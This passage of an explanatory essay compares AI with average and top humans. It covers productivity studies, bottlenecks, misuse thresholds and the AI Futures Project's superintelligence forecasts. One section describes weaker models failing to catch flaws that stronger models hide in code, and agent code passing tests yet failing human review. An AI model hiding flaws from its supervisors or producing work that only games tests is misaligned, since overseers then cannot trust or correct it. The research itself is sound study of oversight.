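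In 2010, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues reported on 112 star life scientists who had died early and unexpectedly. After the deaths, the quality-adjusted output of the stars' collaborators fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. This loss was modest, but it came on top of the papers the stars would have written themselves. In 2019, a team that again included Azoulay found that outsiders published considerably more in the stars' fields after the deaths, and that the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Some stars had apparently discouraged newcomers, so a field may lose less when a star dies than the star's own record suggests.

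Simultaneous discoveries also suggest that no single scientist is essential, because another top scientist can make the same discovery. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. All four were exceptional, so these cases don't show that a crowd of average scientists can replace a top one.

AI research may depend less on rare breakthroughs than theoretical physics does. Developers need less computing power every year to reach a given level of performance, and Genewein and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The small changes seem cumulative, but mostly skilled specialists found them, so the pattern doesn't show that AI with average ability could have.

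Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that a team of ten gets less valuable work done per hour than one researcher who can think, read and type ten times as fast. A team has to divide the problem and keep each member informed, while a faster researcher reaches the next step sooner. She thought Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research as much as it has just by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

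### AI research in 2026

Evidence from Google DeepMind shows that AI can do much of the work while people still limit the pace. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It said that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, but around 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

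The 88% does not measure how much skill the human part requires, since an engineer who approves a routine change counts the same as one who spots a fatal flaw. Either way, as long as most changes have to wait for a person, faster code-writing alone can't speed up the whole process very much.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Google's Gemini models, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The phrase often means AI that builds its successor without people, but The News International describes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, days earlier, Kavukcuoglu had said full recursive self-improvement was still far away, although AI agents were already using part of the lab's computing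 budget to run their own experiments. The two remarks are compatible, but the one published on 29 November is harder to reconcile with October's finding of no significant acceleration, unless the situation changed quickly or he was including help that was too small to count in the October report.

Anthropic may be further along. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the two companies really differ or only measure progress differently.

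Part of the remaining human role is research taste, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and learning from the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from them. For each of eight fixed research problems, a model repeatedly designed experiments, which a separate AI coded and ran so that programming skill would not affect the result. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the experts to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. But the margin of error was wide, and the best of a few experts may be much less skilled than the best in the world.

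TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, where AI seems to be weaker. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding and mathematics problems because a computer can mark the answers. They can't easily do the same for choosing a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. AI may therefore match the best human researchers at running experiments well before it matches them at choosing which ones to run.

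### How AI changes the gap between workers

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 18 business tasks with Boston Consulting Group staff. With AI, the quality of work rose 43% among consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier test and 17% among those in the upper half. The gap between the two halves shrank from 22% to 4%. Other experiments at the time gave similar results. With GPT-4, law students near the bottom of their class caught up with those at the top, and the top students' work became slightly worse.

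A simple model explains why this might happen. Suppose one consultant's reports score 40 out of 100 and another's score 70, and each hands in either their own report or the AI's, whichever is better. An AI that scores 50 raises the first consultant to 50 and leaves the second at 70, so the gap falls from 30 points to 20. An AI that scores 65 cuts the gap to five. Once the AI outscores both consultants, at 90 for example, both hand in its report, the gap is zero, and the employer has little reason to pay for either consultant's skill at writing reports.

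The model leaves out the skill of using AI. GPT-4 also helped the stronger consultants, so they must have been doing more than picking the better of two reports. If good workers are better at giving the AI instructions and catching its mistakes, AI could widen the gap.

Research on programmers has found some evidence of this. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a 2026 study by Daniotti and colleagues, who estimated that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced ones became more productive. The studies are not directly comparable, because Dell'Acqua's team judged the quality of consultants' answers to set questions, while Daniotti's counted contributions to real software. Unlike those consultants,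 programmers on real projects often have to work out what needs doing.

METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, which are far weaker than today's, so the 19% figure is now of historical interest. The developers' mistaken belief is a better reason for caution, because many claims about AI and productivity still depend on workers' own reports.

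### More code, but not much more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. They studied three generations of tools: those that complete a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that complete whole tasks alone. The effects grew with each generation but shrank at each step towards a finished product.

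| Stage of production | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. This slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the figure for releases excludes the most autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity*). Excluding those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

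Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links. Someone has to review the code, combine it with the rest of the program and decide when it is ready, and these steps do not get faster because more code arrives. They estimated that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. The elasticity would be zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are worthless, and infinite for identical nails from two brands.

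A simplified version with one stage shows how strong a limit 0.25 is. Let *C* be the amount of code, *H* the human effort that follows and *Y* the finished output, with all three equal to 1 before AI. If code and human effort have equal weight, which is an assumption for this example, the formula is:

*Y* = (½ *C*⁻³ + ½ *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stayed the same, doubling the code would raise output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%. If AI also doubled what people get done at the later stage, output would double.

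For this kind of work, moving from average to top ability at one step helps much less than becoming adequate at the steps where AI is still poor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but that doesn't mean its research is going eight times as fast.

Software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them. A larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The new apps may be low quality, or people may need time to discover them, and researchers cannot tell which from the data. The first explanation would fit Rosen's theory well, since someone who has an excellent calendar app has no use for mediocre ones.

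### What even the best mind has to wait for

Some limits are unrelated to human reviewers. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei listed several that would apply to his "country of geniuses": experiments and biological processes take time, some questions need data that nobody has, and laws and habits restrict what anyone may do. AI of any ability would still have to wait for cells to grow and for regulators to approve trials. Genewein and colleagues likewise warned that superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate.

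A medicine might take ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and six of trials. Even an infinitely fast mind could only cut this to six years, making development 1.7 times as fast.

However, this calculation treats the trials as fixed, and better thinking can reduce how many a company needs. If one candidate drug in ten succeeds, the company must test ten on average for each medicine. A scientist or AI whose candidates succeeded twice as often would need to test only five. Top ability may be worth most where experiments are slow and expensive, because choosing the wrong one there wastes the most time and money. Even with the limits he listed, Amodei expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, roughly a tenfold increase in speed.

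AI research faces fewer physical delays, since most of its experiments run on computers. They still use scarce hardware, and Cotra treats computing power for experiments as about as important as researchers' labour. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Genewein and colleagues point out that any task that still needs people becomes more valuable to automate as the work around it gets cheaper. Some bottlenecks will therefore attract the money needed to remove them, but money cannot shorten a ten-year study of ageing to a week.

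### When expert skills become available to anyone

AI with average ability mostly gives people skills they already have or could easily hire. It can still do harm in tasks where more workers produce more output, such as writing fraudulent emails. A criminal with 10,000 copies of an average AI can write as many of these as 10,000 average fraudsters.

AI with expert ability brings a different danger, because it could give people the skill to do serious harm. Suppose that one person in a million wants to commit some terrible act, and that one in 100,000 has the skill for it. If the desire and the skill are unrelated, a world of eight billion people contains 8,000 who want to do it, but on average fewer than 0.1 of them have the skill. An AI that supplied the skill to anyone who asked would remove the main obstacle for the 8,000. These numbers are invented, and real attackers also need money,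 materials and practical experience, which an AI can't simply provide. But the example shows why safety researchers worry about AI helping novices even when it knows nothing that experts don't.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, distinguishes two levels of this danger. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" level if it can meaningfully help novices with basic technical training create known threats. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The lower level therefore involves spreading expert skill to more people, while the higher one involves exceeding what experts can do today. A model that matched the average adult at everything would reach neither. Google similarly uses "critical capability levels" and assesses its models separately for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful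 manipulation and loss of control.

Thresholds for automated research are often based on AI's effects rather than on comparisons with people. According to Cotra, Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets its threshold at the point where capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. A threshold like this doesn't require deciding which human the AI must match, but it can show the change only once progress is already faster or the company expects it to be.

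Deciding whether a model is below a threshold also takes judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, including some non-public material, and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion, though this does not mean the risk was high.

### Work that no expert can judge

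As long as AI is no better than experts, they can check its work, though this takes time. They also find problems that automatic checks miss. METR reported that when it ran an AI agent on some of the tasks from its 2025 trial, the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review. If the agent had been a better programmer than any reviewer, only the tests would have been left to check its code.

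People can sometimes check work that is beyond expert ability. A person who could never find a proof can run software that verifies it, and someone who does not understand a chess program's move can see that it won the game. But a proof checker only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, and a person still has to make sure that the statement means what everyone thinks it does. Results can arrive too late to help, as with advice on a treaty meant to last 50 years, or they can mislead, since software may work perfectly until someone triggers a hidden flaw.

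Such systems are also becoming difficult to measure. METR rates many of its test tasks by how long people take to do them, so measuring an AI on months of work can require paying a person for months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

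Developers hope to use weaker AI that they trust to supervise stronger AI that they don't. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT estimated how well this would work by studying games between models, whose strengths they rated on an Elo scale. When the stronger model was rated 400 points above its supervisor, supervision succeeded about 52% of the time in debates, but only about 10% of the time when the supervisor had to find a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in code. Success rates fell further with larger gaps. The games were simplified, but 400 points is a modest gap, a fifth of the gap between a beginner and a world champion at chess.

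People could refuse to use AI work they don't understand. This would be safer, but human reviewers would limit the pace, as they already do for software. People would also lose most of the benefit of AI that is more capable than the best experts. A company that dropped the requirement could move much faster than its competitors, but no one, including the company, could tell from the work alone whether it had made a mistake.

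## Can the gap between average and top humans be used to measure superintelligence?

Most definitions of superintelligence require AI to be "much" or "greatly" better than the best humans, without specifying an amount. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, counts an AI as superintelligent if it is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition puts a number on "much", but the threshold depends on which people are compared and on how far a scale based on human performance can be extended beyond the best human.

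### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks five milestones. The first three concern AI research, and the last two cover cognitive work in general.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Also match the company's top researcher in research taste, which makes all its human researchers obsolete |
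| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the top researcher by twice the gap between the top and median researchers |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

When the group gives dates for "AGI", it means TED-AI. That is close to Aguirre's full AGI and far above the median person.

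To define "virtually all", the group imagines giving the AI the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. A TED-AI could then fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. An ASI could do the same jobs at a level that satisfies the two-times rule.

An earlier list, from April 2025, began with a "superhuman coder". For each research milestone, it also required the company to be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it had researchers, each working 30 times as fast as its best person. The December list dropped these requirements, so its milestones depend much more on the quality of the AI's work.

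### Two versions of the rule

The rule first appeared in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, measured the gap in log space, which means that they compared ratios rather than differences. If *v* is the value of a researcher's work, an AI becomes a SIAR when:

log(*v*_AI / *v*_top) = 2 × log(*v*_top / *v*_median)

If the top researcher is worth four median ones, doubling the gap on a logarithmic scale means a SIAR must be worth 4², or 16, top researchers, which is 64 median ones. Doubling the plain difference would set a much lower standard. The difference between four and one is three, so a SIAR would need to be six above the top researcher's four, making it worth only ten median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred logarithms because they thought these better fitted the spread of ability among AI researchers.

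The December 2025 version measures the gap in SDs instead. It starts by imagining an unlimited number of people produced by whatever process produced the company's researchers, as if one could keep sampling from parallel Earths. The AI has some percentile *p* in this population. The inverse normal function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentile into the number of SDs above the median at which a bell curve reaches it, so the 84th percentile becomes 1. The rule is then:

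*s*_AI = Φ⁻¹(*p*)

(*s*_AI − *s*_top) = 2 × (*s*_top − *s*_median)

The median is at zero SDs, so the threshold is three times the top researcher's score. The parallel Earths remove the ceiling on percentiles, because an unlimited population always includes somebody better.

The two versions agree if the value of research follows a log-normal distribution, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed, because each standard deviation then multiplies value by the same factor. For any other distribution, they can set quite different standards.

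### What nine standard deviations would mean

Suppose a top researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median and has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. The threshold for superintelligence is then 9 standard deviations above the median, or 6 above the top researcher.

The rule does not determine how good an AI at 9 SDs is, because an SD measures how rare an ability is and not what it can achieve. Exponential and linear growth in taste both fit the median and the top researcher exactly, but they give different results for the AI. If taste grows exponentially, every 3 SDs multiply it by 3.7, so the AI has 3.7³, or about 51, times the median researcher's taste and nearly 14 times the top researcher's. If taste grows linearly, the first 3 SDs add 2.7 to the median's 1, so each SD adds 0.9 and the AI has only about 9 times the median's taste and 2.5 times the top researcher's.

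Data from real people can't show which curve is right, because on a bell curve only about one person in nine quintillion (9 × 10¹⁸) is 9 SDs above the median. Roughly 117 billion people have ever lived, and the best of them at any one skill would be expected to be a little under 7 SDs above it. In practice, the forecasters assume a curve that relates taste to SDs and use it to calculate how many SDs above the median the AI is, rather than looking up its percentile.

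The AI safety organisation Redwood Research also measures AI in human SDs. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, it guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 SDs within a profession, with "huge error bars". Effective compute combines the computing power used for training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. At 1.2 SDs each, six tenfold increases (a millionfold increase in total) would take AI from just below the best humans to about 6 SDs above the human range, almost exactly the threshold in the example.

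### The threshold moves with the size of the group

The best of 1,000 people is usually better than the best of 100, so a larger group raises the threshold. The table assumes that ability follows a bell curve and uses the same relation between SDs and taste as the example.

| Size of group | Expected best member | Threshold | Taste at threshold, exponential | Taste at threshold, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
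| 100 | 2.51 SDs | 7.53 SDs | 27 times the median | 7.8 times |
| 1,000 | 3.24 SDs | 9.72 SDs | 69 times | 9.7 times |
| 10,000 | 3.85 SDs | 11.55 SDs | 154 times | 11.4 times |

If a company grew from 100 researchers to 10,000 of the same kind, a SIAR would need nearly six times as much taste on the exponential curve, even though nothing about AI had changed. The parallel Earths don't remove this dependence on company size, because they give the AI a percentile but the top researcher is still the best person the company employs.

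The group's definition of ASI addresses this problem by taking "the median professional" to mean the median person if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained professionally for the task. Otherwise, the group explains, the requirement could vary a lot with the size and competence of each profession. This is a sensible fix, but nobody can observe that hypothetical median. Most people who take the SAT never train as surgeons or composers, and estimates of how well they would have done depend on how much training narrows human differences, which is unsettled. If Barnett is right that training narrows them greatly, the gap is small and ASI is easier to reach.

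Chess shows how much can depend on this imagined median. Elo ratings are already logarithmic, so the April rule puts the threshold above the top human by twice the gap in points. With an average player at 1,500 and Kasparov at 2,851, the gap is 1,351 points and the threshold is 5,553. The best program in 2020 was rated 3,558, so by this rule it was not superintelligent at chess, although no human had any hope of beating it. It would qualify only if the median trained person were rated about 2,500, which is grandmaster strength. Ratings for programs and people are not strictly comparable, but the program is so far below the threshold that this hardly matters.

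On some tasks, the best humans make so few mistakes that no AI could outperform them by the required margin. They already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a good proofreader finds nearly every spelling mistake on a page. The phrase "virtually all cognitive tasks" therefore has to exclude such tasks.

### How the gap affects takeoff

The gap between median and top researchers also helps determine how fast the group expects takeoff to be. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained why he focuses on research taste. A company with unlimited coding labour would still have limited computing power for experiments, so faster coding would eventually hardly help. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. In the model, a researcher with five times the taste learns five times as much from the same computing power.

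Three estimates matter most for this part of the model:

- the ratio of the top researcher's taste to the median researcher's
- how quickly AI moves through the human range of taste as effective compute grows
- how quickly new ideas become harder to find

The first two estimates combine into a number *m*. Each time software efficiency doubles, meaning that developers need half as much computing power for the same performance, AI's research taste grows by a factor of 2^*m*. The third estimate is *β*, where each doubling of efficiency requires the total research done so far to grow by a factor of 2^*β*.

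For taste to double, efficiency must double 1/*m* times. This takes 2^(*β*/*m*) times as much research as the previous doubling of taste did, but research now goes twice as fast. Each doubling of taste therefore takes *b* times as long as the one before:

*b* = 2^(*β*/*m*) / 2 = 2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

If *m* is greater than *β*, then *b* is below 1 and progress keeps accelerating, even without more computing power or better coding. The group calls this a taste-only singularity. If *m* is smaller than *β*, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

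If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months with *b* = 0.7, roughly the value in the *AI 2027* forecast, and 13 years with *b* = 1.2.

The median values in December 2025 were *m* = 0.248 and *β* = 0.315, which give *b* = 1.2. This result depends on the top-to-median ratio, because *m* is proportional to the ratio's logarithm. With a ratio of 3.7 and the other medians unchanged, each doubling takes longer than the last. With a ratio above about 5.3, each takes less time. Whether better taste alone can make AI research keep accelerating could therefore depend on whether the best researcher is worth four median researchers or six, and estimates of this come mostly from asking people.

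How quickly AI moves through the human range is no easier to estimate. The group based its estimate on how long AI had taken to cross that range on other measures, and those times vary from months to decades.

### The forecast of April 2025

In their older, simpler forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027, as in their scenario. They estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help or additional computing power, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

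| Milestone | Speed-up of AI research | Years for humans alone to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| SAR | 25 times | 19 | July 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 times | 95 | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 times | | April 2028 |

The 19 years come from the two-times rule. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that it would take ten years' worth of research to automate the median researcher and five more to reach the top one, which increases the total from 10 to 15 years, a factor of 1.5. A gap twice as large on a log scale means multiplying by 1.5 twice. Fifteen years multiplied by 1.5² is about 34 years, or 19 more. If the step from median to top took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 more years.

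The speed-ups are based partly on a survey of eight current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who were asked how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best researcher rather than the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times overall, and 3.25 times from research taste alone. A SIAR is twice as far above the top researcher as the top researcher is above the median one, so the multiplier was increased by a factor of 3.25², or about 10, from 25 to 250.

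The estimate of 25 depended less on the gap between average and top humans. Two methods gave 24 and 26, and Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside a third result, 417, because it felt too high. For ASI, they reduced a further increase of about 18 times to 8 times to allow for diminishing returns, which gave 2,000.

The forecast's 80% interval for ASI ran from June 2027 to after 2100, and its 80% interval for how long humans alone would take to get from SIAR to ASI ran from 2.4 years to a million years. Because these ranges are so wide, the medians are more useful for understanding the method than for predicting the date.

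### The new model and its revisions

The December 2025 model made fast takeoff look less likely. With Lifland's estimates, each doubling in the median case took 20% longer than the one before, so there was no taste-only singularity. Doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* forecast.

The AI Futures Project's model now also allowed for growth in computing power, which can lead to superintelligence without a singularity. It gave a 26% chance that ASI would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model omits AI's improvements to chip design and production.

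In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of two years for the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence, with perhaps a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. His median date for superintelligence was probably 2036, four years after his median date for the Automated Coder. The two dates can be four years apart even though the median for the step is two years, because long delays at either stage push the later date back.

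Several newspapers reported the December results as Kokotajlo's view. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they had taken the numbers from the model's website, which displayed Lifland's estimates by default.

By April 2026 the dates had moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. They made these changes mainly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than they expected, which is not evidence about the gap between median and top researchers.

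The AI Futures Project revised some of its estimates of the gap in August 2026, after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, an organisation that tests research taste. In those results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised two estimates: the top-to-median ratio, from 3.7 to 4, and the rate at which AI's taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, chose 4.35 and 2.69. Kokotajlo kept his estimates of about 4 and 3.

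Lifland's two changes together raise *m* by about 16%. Applied to the December medians, that increase would make each doubling take about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%. But the revision also slows takeoff somewhat, because the model now includes the time needed to train a new AI before anyone benefits from better algorithms.

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about takeoff mostly because they expect AI's taste to improve at different speeds. In April, replacing Kokotajlo's estimate of 3 for this speed with Lifland's 2.1 lengthened the time from Automated Coder to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said that their forecasts were not converging, even though Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

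All the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, assumes the same in its default course of events. Superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in that scenario if the American and Chinese governments did not act to delay it.

### Does the scale hold beyond the best human?

One reader of the December model asked whether someone 9 SDs above the median would have research ideas 50 times as good. The forecasters replied with survey answers from 12 people. They used these to compare how much research taste grows per SD between the 90th percentile and the top with how much it grows per SD between the median and the top. Steady exponential growth would make the two equal. The median ratio between them was 1.01 assuming respondents had a group of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 assuming a group of 100.

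The forecasters advised taking this with "a huge grain of salt". Even with 12,000 respondents, the survey could support the exponential curve only up to the level of the best human, and the dispute is about the curve beyond that level. The model flattens the curve as taste approaches an assumed upper limit, but nobody has measured that limit.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had made a more general argument that abilities well beyond the best human's are possible. They wrote that it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were exactly at the limit of research taste. They argued that among the people of a thousand or a million Earths, someone would have perhaps ten times the taste of today's best, and that AI designs could vary far more than human brains do.

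The first part of this is persuasive, but the tenfold figure does not fit their own assumptions. On a bell curve, the best researcher in a thousand groups of 1,000 would be only about 1.6 SDs above the best in a single group, and the best in a million groups would be about 2.8 SDs above. If 3 SDs multiply taste by 3.7, the first would have about twice the taste of today's best researcher, and the second about three and a half times. A tenfold difference would require a much heavier tail than a log-normal distribution has. They called the estimate highly speculative.

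Other critics accept the scale but doubt that better taste would speed up research so much. One version of this objection is that if 10% of researchers' time goes on something AI can't accelerate, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this holds only if the work stays the same. As with drug trials, choosing better experiments reduces how many a company has to run. This is a good answer, but it assumes that the best humans have missed much more informative experiments.

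Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed with other forecasters about diminishing returns. The usual measure is *r*, the number of times research output doubles when total effort doubles. Progress accelerates by itself if *r* is above 1. Their median estimate was about 4. Tom Davidson, whose earlier takeoff model they drew on, had lowered his estimate from 2 to 1.2, while Erdil and Barnett at Epoch AI thought *r* was probably near or below 1 after allowing for scarce computing power and data.

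Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that Davidson's estimate underweighted new abilities, because it was based mainly on how little compute newer algorithms need to match old performance. They pointed out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best programs. But the medians in their December model imply an *r* of about 0.8 for research taste alone, so their central estimate had by then moved to the critics' side of the threshold.

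The pseudonymous writer titotal criticized the part of the *AI 2027* forecast that predicts when AI will automate coding. In an interview with AXRP, Lifland conceded some of the specific errors but rejected the broader argument that such modelling has little value. He also said that this part of the old model mistakenly treated AI that doubles the speed of research as doubling the rate of progress indefinitely, although each further improvement is harder to find.

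METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts the automation of research without using the gap between average and top humans. In its model, AI takes over a growing fraction *f* of research tasks and people divide their labour *L* among the rest, so each remaining task gets *L*/(1 − *f*). Once AI does 90% of the tasks, people can put ten times as much work into each of the others. The equations have no term for research taste, so they avoid the weakest estimates in the AI Futures model. But the model counts automated tasks, so it cannot show how far an AI surpasses the best researcher.

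Better tests of research taste could replace some of the guesses, at least within the human range. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they collect citations, which avoids the need for expert judges, and tests whether models can predict which approaches will succeed. However, citations partly measure fame and exist only for published research.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark compares models' opinions of research proposals with those of experienced AI safety researchers. People often disagree about proposals, so the benchmark concentrates on cases where they agree and scores models by how well they match the human view. This is reasonable for a model that can't yet judge research as well as experts do. But an AI far above the best researcher would sometimes see that the experts were all wrong, and it would lose points each time.

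## Would a machine that matches the average human at everything already be superintelligent?

Some writers think that AGI and superintelligence would arrive together, because a machine that was average at everything would already be more than human. Hardly anyone is average or better at every skill. A machine's skills would also be uneven, so most would be far above average by the time the worst one reached average. Software can also run faster than a brain, and in many copies. In *AGI implies ASI*, Oblinger relies on speed and copying, and claims only a limited kind of superintelligence, though people could still lose control of it.

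The AGI in this argument matches the median adult, except where a source sets another standard.

### How rare is it to be above average at everything?

Suppose there are ten skills, and being good at one makes a person no more likely to be good at another. Half of all people are above the median in the first skill, half of those are also above it in the second, and so on. The share above the median in all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, which is nearly eight million people worldwide. With 33 unrelated skills, we would expect fewer than one living person to be above the median in all of them.

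Real skills are related, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The usual measure of this is the correlation, written *ρ*, which is 0 for unrelated skills and 1 for skills that rise and fall together exactly. In *Orthant Probabilities and the Attainment of Maxima on a Vertex*, Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020) give a formula for the share of people above the median in all of *n* skills, if every pair has the same correlation and scores follow bell curves:

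*f*(*n*, *ρ*) = E[Φ(*Z*√(*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)))ⁿ]

*Z* is the part of a person's ability that affects every skill, Φ gives the fraction of a bell curve below a given point, and E is the average over all people.

When the correlation is 0.5, the formula gives exactly 1 in *n* + 1. Each score is then the sum of two equally variable parts, a general ability and a knack for that skill. Somebody is above the median in all ten skills if their general ability more than makes up for their weakest knack. The chance of this is the same as the chance that the first of eleven random draws from the same bell curve is the largest, which is one in eleven.

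| Correlation between skills | Above the median in all of 10 skills | Above the median in all of 100 skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 0.3 | About 1 in 27 | About 1 in 2,400 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 101 |

Even with 100 skills and a modest correlation of 0.3 between them, more than three million people would be above the median in all 100. The claim that nobody is average or better at everything is therefore too strong for a list of ordinary skills, unless the list is very long or the skills are nearly unrelated.

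Gignac, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, simulated a population using published correlations between intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. According to a summary of *The number of exceptional people*, 16.27% of people are above average on all three, compared with 12.5% if the traits were independent. Most of the difference comes from a correlation of 0.42 between conscientiousness and emotional stability, because intelligence has almost no correlation with either. Only one of the three traits is a cognitive ability, so the result can't be extended to a list of mental skills.

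It is much rarer to be *close* to average at everything. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) examined ten body measurements of 4,063 American airmen and counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 SDs of the mean. Of these men, 1,055 were of average height, and 302 of those also had an average chest. Only 28 men were average on the first five measurements, and two on the first nine. Nobody was average on all ten, even though the measurements were correlated. If they had been unrelated, only about six men would have been average on the first five. The study covered bodies rather than skills, but a machine that was exactly average at every task would probably have a profile that no human has.

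The machine's profile would be unusual, but its ability would not be great, because half of all adults would still do better at any given task. A small group of people can also match its breadth. If we pick ten people at random and test them on 100 unrelated skills, there is about a 91% chance that, for every skill, at least one of them is above the median. The chance is at least as high if the skills are correlated.

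The median adult is also a very low standard for specialised work. The typical adult often cannot do such work at all, so a machine that cannot do it either meets the standard. Breadth becomes much more impressive if the machine has to match the median surgeon at surgery and the median translator at translation, since nobody has ever been a competent professional in every field.

### The weakest task sets the date

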